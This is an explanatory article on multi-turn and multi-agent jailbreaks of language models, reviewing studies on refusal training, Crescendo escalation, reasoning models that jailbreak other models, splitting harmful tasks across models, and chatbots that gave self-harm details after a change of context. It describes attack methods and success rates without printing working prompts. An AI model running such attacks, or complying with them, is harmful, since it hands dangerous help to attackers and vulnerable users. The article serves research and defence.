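# Multi-step and multi-agent jailbreaks of language models, and why models that recognise harm still comply

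## What jailbreaks are and how models learn to refuse

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a language model give help its developer trained or configured it to withhold. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text to produce the next words. Their developers then train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, malware or disinformation. People have looked for ways around those refusals since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some publish what they find, while others, The Indian Express reports, keep it secret so that the companies cannot fix the weakness first. Developers now accept reports of jailbreaks from outside researchers, much as software firms accept bug reports. According to Kumari (2026), in *Explained*, the industry's Frontier Model Forum has released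 a first framework for rating how serious each jailbreak is.

### What the model receives

To the user, a chat looks like an exchange with something that remembers. The model itself keeps nothing between messages. Each time the user writes, the application assembles the whole conversation so far, including any standing instructions from the developer, and the model reads all of it as a single input before it produces the next reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the interface as "stateless" for this reason: the programmer sends the full history with every request. (A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a short while and spares the programmer the resending.)

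A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Earlier turns remain part of the model's input, so anything in the history, such as a reason the user gave at the start, can affect a much later answer. Multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo, which Microsoft described in 2024, exploit this. The history is also only text. According to Anthropic's guide, the programmer can write the earlier replies in it, so they need not have come from Claude.

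A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Google's *Manage application history* advises programmers to cut or summarise older messages to stay under this limit. In an application that does this, the model may no longer receive something the user said at the beginning of a very long conversation.

### How training produces refusals

Developers train language models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from general text such as encyclopaedia articles, news and computer code. A model at this stage has no settled habit of declining requests, and The Indian Express notes that people can coax one into explaining how to buy illegal firearms. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and add safety training, which teaches it which requests to decline and how. In its simplest form, safety training shows the model thousands of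 requests it should not answer, in the hope that it will recognise similar ones. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the harmful part of a request.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Every training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what a safe answer may contain. The developers attach the specification to the prompt and have a reasoning model consult it and answer. A second model judges the answers and removes the unsafe ones. The developers then remove the specification and train the new model on the prompts with the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. The examples teach it to answer harmless questions in full, to give only general information on restricted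 topics, and to decline with a short reason and some alternatives when no part of the request is safe to meet.

In the next stage the model produces its own replies and receives a reward for each. One score, *s*, runs from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance with it. Another, *h*, runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

OpenAI calculates the reward by multiplying a response's helpfulness score by its safety score. To use invented numbers, suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A refusal that gives a reason and points to something useful might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, while a curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. Training therefore pushes the model to give whatever help it safely can.

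OpenAI's earlier models learned a cruder choice, either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user appeared to want. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness by asking the older model o3 for the same information about igniting fireworks in two wordings. It answered the drier, more technical wording in full and refused the blunter one. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, the newer training gave safer answers where the user's purpose was unclear and did about as well as the old training on openly malicious requests. OpenAI was testing its own method, and another of its models did much of the grading, but the comparison included two models that differed only in their safety training, which is about as well controlled as tests in this area get.

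### Classifiers beside the model

Safety training changes the model itself, while a safety classifier is a separate system that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as dangerous. In a July 2026 post on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes the classifiers as AI systems that accompany the model, and lists them alongside access controls, safety training and later monitoring.

Programmers can tell a model's own refusal from a classifier's block. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the model's refusal arrives as ordinary text, whereas a block ends the reply with a machine-readable marker and names the policy area, for example cyber. After a block, the application has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the conversation. Otherwise the refusals continue, presumably because every later request includes that turn.

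Classifiers need extra computing power because they have to read everything. To reduce this, Anthropic has built a version in which a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The company puts the extra computation at about 1%. Classifiers also flag some harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately draws the line broadly enough for this to happen, and it drew the line more broadly for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

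A jailbreak may get past the model's training and still be blocked by a classifier, so a product that blocks every attack in a test may contain a model that would have answered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar combination of trained refusals, classifiers, and detection after the fact for the company's model GPT-6 Astra.

### Testing, and what counts as a jailbreak

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The model under attack is called the target model. A person or a model then judges whether each reply is harmful, and a model used for this is called the judge model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which an attack gets a reply that the judge counts as harmful.

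Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, took 32 harmful requests from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic and sorted the replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 unaltered requests, or 3%. Their best single attack raised that to 94%. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked, so the rate was 100% if any success counts. The success rate therefore depends a good deal on how many tries the attacker gets. It also depends on what the tester counts. Kumari cites Anthropic's report that classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but that rate is over 10,000 jailbreak prompts and may differ from a rate over goals.

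A jailbreak differs from an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date or sum, because a jailbroken model may do the task well. Wei and colleagues did not grade the answers for accuracy, but their impression was that many were informative and correct. GPT-4 answered only one request without any attack, and that case is closer to an ordinary mistake.

Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the hostile text comes from a third party, and the user is the victim rather than the person trying to get round the safeguards. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the assistant follows an instruction hidden in the page to forward the user's email. The two terms are sometimes used interchangeably, as in *Quantifying the Unruly*, from 0DIN, a firm that analyses jailbreak tactics. A single attack can also be both, for instance when text planted in a document gets a model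 to produce something its developer trained it to withhold.

### Two causes proposed in 2023

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. Both are easiest to see in a harmless example, such as a bookshop's AI assistant that its developer has trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel.

The developer has also trained this assistant to follow formatting instructions. A customer asks for a plot summary in five parts, with the fifth covering the last chapter. The assistant must either break the format by omitting that part or break the rule about endings by supplying it. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to do as users ask and to stay safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes the first two goals conflict with the third. Once a reply has begun as an answer, pretraining makes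 the model more likely to continue than to switch abruptly to a refusal. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. The published objective for InstructGPT, on which they say GPT-4 was based, includes a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, so training involves some trade-off between safety and pretrained habits from the start.

Now suppose that every example that taught the assistant to keep endings secret was in English, and a customer asks in Welsh. The model learned Welsh in pretraining, so it understands the question and reveals the murderer. This is called mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so the model has abilities that its refusal training didn't cover.

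Some of the evidence for the first cause came from two families of attack that constrained the form of the reply to rule out a refusal. They got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 22% and 25% of the requests. When the researchers altered the constraints to allow a refusal, the figures fell to 6% and zero. Evidence for the second cause came from comparing models on requests written in a certain text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%, so its greater ability also made it more vulnerable to this attack. Patching known attacks did not help much. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained against them, but at least one other attack worked on each of the 32 requests.

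The authors argued from this that larger models would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter cannot flag harmful text in an encoding it can't read. They acknowledged that their evidence was indirect, since they had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude.

Those models have long been superseded, and results since then are mixed. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in August 2026, reports that one set of attacks, run against four frontier models, produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the two weakest and none on the two strongest. Jailbreaks for the two strongest models may still exist, but the 2023 results include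 nothing comparable. However, MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under attack than in normal use. The Indian Express reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 systems by putting requests into verse. The second cause seems to explain this, as safety training had probably included little verse.

The explanation remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but describes the reasons for such failures as still insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes up the second cause and tests whether techniques that a model resists one at a time succeed when combined. Neither cause requires that the model fail to recognise the harm, and under competing objectives it might recognise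 the harm and still answer.

### Who is asking

People with very different needs can send a model the same words. Anthropic wrote in a July 2026 post that much of a security tester's daily work looks exactly like an attack, and that the difference is who is doing it and under what authorisation. A model can rarely establish either from a conversation. The Indian Express describes how the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a network simply by telling it that this was a penetration test. If a claim to be testing unlocked the answer, attackers would make it too. It therefore seems right for the model to give an unverified tester the same refusal as anyone else, and for the developer to meet the tester's needs outside the chat, through vetted access (OpenAI is opening Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group first) and a channel for reporting what they find.

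A model should not give the information to someone who means to hurt other people, and it has little reason to keep the conversation going. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's policy for GPT-5 is that the model should disengage and courteously refuse once a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information is general enough that the policy would otherwise allow it. The developer can also act on the user's account. For Astra, for example, OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it rates as higher risk.

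A model should also withhold the dangerous detail from a person in distress who may hurt themselves. But because the person has just disclosed that they are at risk, the model should stay with them rather than end the conversation, and help them reach someone who can support them. It should keep doing all of this even if a later message changes the subject or gives a different reason for asking, since the disclosure is still in the history that the model reads.

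## A study of self-harm questions: stated intent set aside after a change of context

In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'* (July 2025), Schoene and Canca of Northeastern University tested whether a user's stated wish to hurt themselves still affects a chatbot's later answers. Several popular chatbots refused at first, but gave dangerous information once the user offered a different reason for asking.

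Anyone thinking about suicide or self-harm can call or text 988 in the United States, ring Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK, or look up a local service in the Find A Helpline directory.

### The two conversations

The researchers wrote two test conversations by hand, one about self-harm and one about suicide, and refined them by trial and error. The user opens each with a request that makes the intention plain, and later claims another purpose for the questions. The user never takes back the first message or explains that it was a misunderstanding.

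Schoene and Canca tried both conversations on six consumer chatbots: ChatGPT with GPT-4o on paid and free accounts, Perplexity, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Pi. The safeguards failed in four chatbots in the self-harm conversation (paid ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Claude) and in two in the suicide conversation (paid ChatGPT and Perplexity). Paid ChatGPT refused again partway through the suicide conversation, but went back to answering after the next message. A practising doctor reviewed the claims in the answers and confirmed that the information was dangerous.

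According to the paper's introduction, five of the six models gave enough information to answer the original question in at least one conversation, but the results table shows only four. Four is the better-supported figure, because the descriptions of each model also show that free ChatGPT and Pi did not give that information in either conversation.

Even the count of four depends on what qualifies as a failure. Schoene and Canca mark Claude as failing on self-harm in their table, but in the text they describe its answers as high-level, with no explicit methods, and note that it directed the user to help. They acknowledge that they set no rigorous threshold. A reader who counts only specific information as a failure could reasonably arrive at three.

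The paper also reports a single outcome for each chatbot and conversation, although a model's replies vary from one run to the next. The researchers altered the wording slightly for some chatbots and stopped early with some that kept declining. On the free ChatGPT account, they used GPT-4o until they reached the usage limit and then continued with the standard model, which may partly explain why the paid and free versions gave such different results. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs show that widely used products could fail in this way in 2025, but there were too few to show much about how often it happened.

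### Whether a disclosure should keep the protection on

Schoene and Canca think the first refusals were right and the models' mistake was to drop them. They suggest that the model either failed to retain the opening message, which they think unlikely because it seemed to retain other parts of the conversation, or gave the new purpose more weight than the earlier intention. Both explanations are guesses, since they couldn't see inside the models.

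They propose that when a user discloses certain kinds of imminent, high-risk intent, the model should switch on a protection that is much harder to switch off. This would cover suicide and self-harm, as well as violence against others, such as partner abuse or a mass shooting. According to the suicide prevention research they cite, distracting a person, or slowing them down between thought and action, can avert impulsive harm. A refusal that lasts for one or two messages delays the person very little.

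Some people who trigger such a protection will have good reasons for their questions, as a clinician or researcher might. But in the tests an unchecked claim about purpose was enough to undo the safeguard, and ignoring such claims seems to deprive real professionals of little. A model can still safely discuss warning signs, how to ask a patient about suicidal thoughts, and how to plan for a crisis, which covers most of what a clinician would want from it. Schoene and Canca suggest requiring verified credentials for some abilities, much as OpenAI does for security testers.

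People who have recovered are a harder case. Someone who was suicidal last year may want to talk about it, and a model that treats every mention as an emergency would be tiresome and perhaps hurtful. The same goes for someone who misspoke or made a dark joke that the model took literally. Both can explain themselves, which the user in the tests never did, and the model should then adjust its tone and return to what they wanted to discuss. But someone still at risk can give the same explanation, so it makes sense for the model to keep withholding details of methods even after a retraction. This restriction can stay in place for a long time if it covers only those details, because a person who is well loses almost nothing by not having them.

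Schoene and Canca acknowledge that their proposal protects only people who disclose. Developers still need limits that apply whatever the user has disclosed. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites World Health Organization guidance as a standard for safe answers. That guidance recommends against describing suicide methods in detail and emphasises referral to crisis services.

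Withholding information is only part of a good response. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most of the models rarely refused to engage, but one refused for 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. Labelling the posts as expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm made the models engage more, but didn't reliably make their replies safer. When the researchers instead supplied a protocol, written with clinicians' help, for acknowledging the disclosure, checking on immediate safety and encouraging support, both refusals and risky replies fell. A protection that only flags a person as at risk may therefore do little good unless the model also has guidance on how to respond.

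The same problem appears in a larger test by the data company Scale AI. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) scored 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, using criteria that clinicians had written or revised. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted for connecting the person with help, though most of those conversations offered some way to reach a human being. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46% of those for calming the situation, a weakness that would not have shown up in a count of refusals.

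### What developers have acknowledged and changed

OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the month after the first version of Schoene and Canca's paper. It said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a helpline at first but, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. Schoene and Canca's conversations contained only about ten user messages, and some failures came within the first few, so length probably doesn't explain their results.

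In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) found independent evidence that conversation length matters too. They inserted statements with or without suicidal thoughts into real therapy transcripts after 0 to 200 turns. Models detected the suicidal thoughts less reliably the later the statement came, and their detection worsened relative to that of clinicians.

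OpenAI and Anthropic have reported improvements on their own tests. The Decoder reports that GPT-5's compliance with OpenAI's standards in suicide-related conversations rose from 77% to 91%, and that OpenAI says the updated model is more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, against 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Those tests check for both refusing too much and sharing too much.

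OpenAI moved closer to Schoene and Canca's proposal in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier signs of intent, even if the request would look ordinary by itself. A separate model now also writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about serious risks, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time, which seems a sensible compromise for people who have since recovered.

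OpenAI reports that safe responses on suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails. It also tested everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

### Tests of newer models

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, reran Schoene and Canca's two conversations 100 times each on newer models. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave safe responses nearly every time. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, whose mental health chatbot, Ash, competes with these models, so they had no incentive to overstate the models' safety. This is good evidence that this weakness is largely gone from OpenAI's models. But Schoene and Canca had told OpenAI about their findings before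 publishing, and the company may have trained against this pattern without fixing others like it.

Another part of the same study gives some reason to suspect this. The researchers gave the models ten other prompts about suicide and self-harm, again 100 times each, and a judge model rated 12% of GPT-5's answers harmful, 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's. They then added one line that changed the context, and the rates became 13%, 54% and 23%. The added line had a fairly modest effect, and the original rates are more worrying. The judge rated only 0.4% of Ash's answers to the original prompts harmful, but most of the study's authors work for Ash's maker, so this comparison needs more caution than the rerun.

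Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude using fake teen accounts. After a tester signalled a crisis, Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when the tester pushed back or tried to change the subject. This is close to what Schoene and Canca asked for, and the model tested is a successor to one they marked as failing. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) sets up a more controlled test, in which simulated teenagers face identical situations but differ in how openly they disclose and how they react to a refusal.

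Results also depend on how the tester reaches the model. In March 2026 Cantor and colleagues asked five models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, through both the consumer apps and the API, the interface that programmers use to build their own products. On the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the apps answered directly 4.6% of the time and the API 24.8%. Schoene and Canca had tested consumer chatbots, whereas Stamatis and colleagues did their near-perfect rerun through the API. Since the API is usually less protected, ChatGPT itself would probably do at least as well. A company that builds a homework helper or a game on the API can't assume that its product has the app's protections.

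Current models have more trouble when the user never states an intention outright. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and added five passing remarks, such as mentions of sleeping badly or withdrawing from friends. None amounted to a crisis, but together they were cause for concern. The researchers put all five in the last message in some runs and spread them across the conversation in others. Other versions dealt with psychosis and domestic abuse. Experienced mental health support workers helped write the remarks and set the standard for a good reply, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the person's safety before the task.

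GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met that standard in 26% to 59% of conversations when the remarks came together, but in only 3% to 6% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5 fell from 97% to 87% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%. The support workers' expectations hardly changed between the two versions. Another Claude model judged the replies, which could have biased the results towards Claude, but one of the researchers scored 80 replies separately and agreed closely with it. Peart and colleagues suggest that the gap between developers may come from their written guidelines, because Anthropic asks Claude in its guidelines to volunteer information that a user would want and to protect the user's interests. They say their data can't confirm this.

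They used the API, with no standing instructions from a developer and with the models' reasoning switched off, so people who use the apps may get better replies. For *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three apps, ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao, in July and August 2026. They wrote eight fictional conversations in which the risk of suicide grew over five messages, and tried each on all three apps. In 12 of the 24 conversations, the app directed the person to suitable help in time. When they put the messages into one prompt, with an instruction to consider everything in it, the apps did so in 21 of 24 cases. The instruction may account for part of the difference. ChatGPT did equally well in both formats, which fits OpenAI's account of its May update, although eight conversations are a small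 sample for judging one app.

Peart and colleagues warn that a model which gets better at connecting scattered remarks may start to interrupt people who mention one late night, and they recommend including such harmless remarks in future tests. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers seeking its grants, also asks them to count over-refusal as a failure alongside harm. A protection that stays on after a disclosure needs to be tested for over-refusal too, with users who have recovered or who misspoke.

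## Attacks that use several turns or several models

In Schoene and Canca's tests, the user stated a harmful purpose in the first message, and the model only had to keep taking it into account. Attackers are rarely so open. In a multi-turn attack, they spread the request over a conversation so that no single message has to look harmful. In a multi-agent attack, they use at least one more model, either to persuade the target model or to do part of the harmful task. These attacks succeed where a safeguard relies on a wrong assumption about how a harmful request will arrive.

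### Gradual escalation

The bookshop assistant from the earlier example must never give away the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks about one suspect's alibi, and the assistant answers because one alibi doesn't reveal the ending. After enough questions like this, the customer has ruled out every suspect but one. A shop that checks each question separately will find nothing wrong with any of them.

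*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack based on this principle that was developed at Microsoft. The conversation starts harmlessly and moves towards the goal in small steps, building on what the model has already written. Input filters rely on harmful requests containing harmful text, but the user's messages in a Crescendo conversation contain hardly any.

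The researchers compare this to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, where someone who has agreed to a small favour is more likely to agree to a larger one. Their more technical explanation is that models tend to continue a pattern and are strongly influenced by recent text, especially their own. This resembles the competing objectives described in 2023, since pretraining makes models more likely to continue a subject than to break off. The researchers also suggest that the accumulated text eventually overrides the safety training, but confirming this would require examining the model's internal states.

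The researchers first tried Crescendo by hand on chat systems running GPT-4, two Gemini models, Claude 2 and Claude 3, with ten tasks each. It worked in 49 of the 50 cases. In two of the 49, a filter on Gemini's output caught the reply, and the researchers confirmed the jailbreak by using the API without the filter. The tasks ranged from making weapons to writing a rant full of swearing, so the successes vary widely in seriousness. The researchers usually reworded messages that the model had refused and allowed themselves up to four attempts per task, so a single conversation would have succeeded less often.

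Russinovich and colleagues then automated the attack and compared it with earlier methods on a standard set of harmful requests. The automated attack did 29% to 61% better on GPT-4 and 49% to 71% better on Gemini Pro. GPT-4 also judged the results, and it sometimes acknowledged that the target had completed the task but did not record a success because that would break its own rules. The researchers added a second judge to catch such cases.

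Crescendo has since become less effective against some models. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested it under standardised conditions and found that it succeeded on 74.2% of harmful requests with GPT-4o and 24.1% with GPT-5. That is a large improvement, but a safeguard that fails on a quarter of harmful requests is still weak. The GPT-5 result may also reflect OpenAI's classifiers as well as the model.

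In Scale AI's study *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers used multi-turn conversations to attack four research defences, all built on Meta's small Llama 3 8B model. They attempted 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a common test set. Up to three people tried each request, and each had 30 minutes and didn't know what the others had done. Human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes.

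| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

Only LAT and CYGNET fit the study's headline finding of a success rate above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates. Attacks on RR failed in nearly half the cases, and DERTA already performed poorly against automated attacks. The 0% success rates for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, so they aren't directly comparable with the study's result for human attackers.

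A larger problem is that the study changed several things at once. It replaced programs with people and single prompts with conversations, and it gave the people up to an hour and a half in total. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the human and automated rates. We can't tell from their results how much the turns contributed, but the results do show that scores against automated attacks are a poor guide to how well a defence will work against a person. CYGNET did better than RR in the automated tests but worse against the human testers. None of the four defences had a separate safety classifier, which might have caught some of the replies.

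The testers also attacked a model whose developers had used "unlearning", a method meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity, but they recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions on the subject, twice as many as all six automated attacks combined. The work took 240 hours in total. Unlearning had evidently made the knowledge harder to reach but had not removed it.

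### Models that attack other models

Adapting an attack to the target model's replies over a conversation takes time and some skill, and developers could once rely on this to limit the number of attackers. Language models can now hold these conversations. The term "multi-agent" often refers to this arrangement, in which one model attacks another. It can also refer to several models that each do a harmless-looking part of a task without attacking one another, which requires different safeguards.

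*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, August 2025) describes an experiment in which four models attacked nine others. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. These reasoning models work through a problem in a scratchpad before they reply, so they could plan without the target seeing. The researchers gave each attacker a harmful goal and some general instructions, then left it to talk to each target for ten turns. With 70 goals, this came to 25,200 messages. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, giving a 5 only to detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves and agreed closely with the judges.

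The reported overall success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced at least one top-scoring reply. It isn't the chance that a given attack will work. Even in cybercrime, where the attacks did best, only 7.89% of individual replies got the top score.

The results for each target are more informative. They count the goals on which at least one attacker got a top-scoring reply from that target:

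| Target model | Share of the 70 goals |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |

Claude gave a top-scoring reply on two goals, and DeepSeek-V3 did so on 63. Developers in 2025 could evidently build safeguards that withstood this attack, but some had not done so.

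As a control, the researchers put the 70 requests to the targets directly. The average harm score was below 0.5, and DeepSeek-V3, the worst performer, gave replies with the highest harm score to only three requests, so the targets did have working safeguards against the plain requests. Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average score in this control, even though it resisted the conversations best, which suggests that a test with direct requests can't predict how a model will do under sustained pressure. But each target faced four attackers for ten turns apiece, so the control compares one message with up to forty and can't separate the effect of the persuasion from the effect of the extra attempts.

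The journal version (Hagendorff et al., 2026, *Nature Communications*) has a second control that is better suited to this. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, played the attacker on a random selection of the goals, with the same instructions and the same ten turns. Only four of 900 replies got the top score. The attacker's quality therefore seems to matter, and having ten turns achieves little by itself.

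The authors' conclusion that advanced reasoning is essential to the attack goes further than their data, because at least one reasoning model was a poor attacker. Qwen3 235B got top-scoring replies on 12.86% of the goals, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1. It tended to reveal its strategy to the target, and sometimes it got confused about its role and started defending against the jailbreak. Its average harm score was 0.55, lower than the 0.885 that the ordinary model achieved on its smaller set of goals.

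The claim that the attack requires no expertise also needs some qualification. Attackers that received only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to do so. The longer instructions, which the researchers had refined through extensive testing, supplied most of the persuasion that the attackers used. But somebody has to write such instructions only once, and anyone who has them can then run the attack cheaply, so the researchers' worry about cost still seems right.

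The study also warns of an "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models gets better at undermining other models' safeguards. This is plausible, but the study covers attackers from roughly a single generation, so it can't show a trend. More capable models might also be better defenders.

Some of the targets that were easiest to jailbreak added disclaimers, for example that the content was fictional or for education only. Grok 3 did so in 60.29% of its replies and DeepSeek-V3 in 45.39%. This might mean that the models recognised the harm and answered anyway, although a disclaimer can also be a habit of style or a response to the attacker's framing. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew after succeeding, citing ethical constraints, but the target had already supplied the information. Developers who train models to refuse harmful requests may also need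 to train them not to pursue such requests on someone else's behalf.

### Combinations of individually safe models

An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. This defeats any safeguard that can't detect the harm without seeing the whole goal. A safeguard that reads the full history has the necessary information when all the parts appear in one conversation, but no developer has it when the attacker sends the parts to different models, often run by different companies.

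Suppose the bookshop's assistant will describe any chapter but won't name the murderer. A rival shop's assistant has no such rule but hasn't read the book. Neither can spoil the ending alone, but a customer who takes the first assistant's chapter descriptions to the second may well learn who did it, without the first assistant ever breaking its rule.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, set out this argument formally. The attacker has a set of models *M*. In each round *n* the attacker chooses a model *m*ₙ and writes an input *x*ₙ, with all the earlier outputs to draw on, and receives

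*o*ₙ = *m*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

A function *r* gives 1 if an output achieves the harmful aim and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wins by getting *r*(*o*ₙ) = 1 within a fixed number of rounds. The usual way to test a model is to play this game with only that model in *M*. But an attacker who loses with model A alone and with model B alone may still win with both, because B's input can now include something useful that A wrote and that B couldn't have produced.

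The two models can be safe for different reasons. A is a leading model that could do the harmful task but refuses. B is a weaker model with little refusal training that would do the task but isn't capable enough. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one, so the attacker can give the first part to A and the second to B. The attacker hasn't jailbroken A, because A gave no help that its developer had trained it to withhold. Jones and colleagues therefore argue that the risk would remain even if developers made their models impossible to jailbreak.

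The task in their main experiment was to write code with a deliberate security flaw. They paired three Claude 3 models with five weaker open models on 300 test cases, and GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 2% of cases, but together they succeeded in 42.7%.

The researchers also had one model do both parts of the task, to check whether splitting it was enough. Llama 2 70B then reached 3.3% and Claude 3 Opus stayed at zero, so most of the gain came from combining the models. This control is well chosen, because without it one could object that any division of the task would have helped.

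The gains were uneven, however. Llama 2 13B never got above 4% with any partner. Mistral 7B was hardly safe to begin with, since it could do the task 24.3% of the time alone, and it reached 49.7% with Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25.3% to 31.3%. The title's phrase "combinations of safe models" fits the Llama pairings better than the Mistral and Mixtral ones.

They found similar effects with other tasks. Combining two image generators raised the rate of realistic explicit images in unusual settings from 2% to 30%, based on the researchers' own hand labels. In a test of hacking scripts, the best pair of models succeeded 21.5% of the time, while the weaker model in that pair succeeded 10.8% of the time alone. They also tested manipulative social media posts, but GPT-4 simulated the readers, so the result is weak evidence about real people.

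All of these models are now old, and a Claude model wrote the programming questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try very hard to jailbreak the stronger models, so a good jailbreak might have worked better than combining models on some tasks. They found that success generally rose with the ability of both models, and they expect the problem to grow. Newer pairings would still need to be tested, because the developers of the weaker models may have improved refusal training too.

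Whatever the exact numbers, a model that can't do a task and a model that refuses to do it may complete it together, and testing each separately can't rule this out. It's harder to say what developers should do about this, because ordinary programming help is useful to nearly everyone, and a model that refused whatever could form part of an attack would be useless. Textbooks and search engines could also be described as safe alone and dangerous in combination. Jones and colleagues accept the trade-off and ask developers to weigh a capability's benefits against its risks, given the other models that people can already use. They also want developers to repeat this assessment throughout a model's life, since a weak model released next year could complete a task that no current one can. This seems right, but it's a lot of work. Their experiment with flawed code alone produced about 12,000 outputs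 while covering only eight models.

### More turns or more attempts

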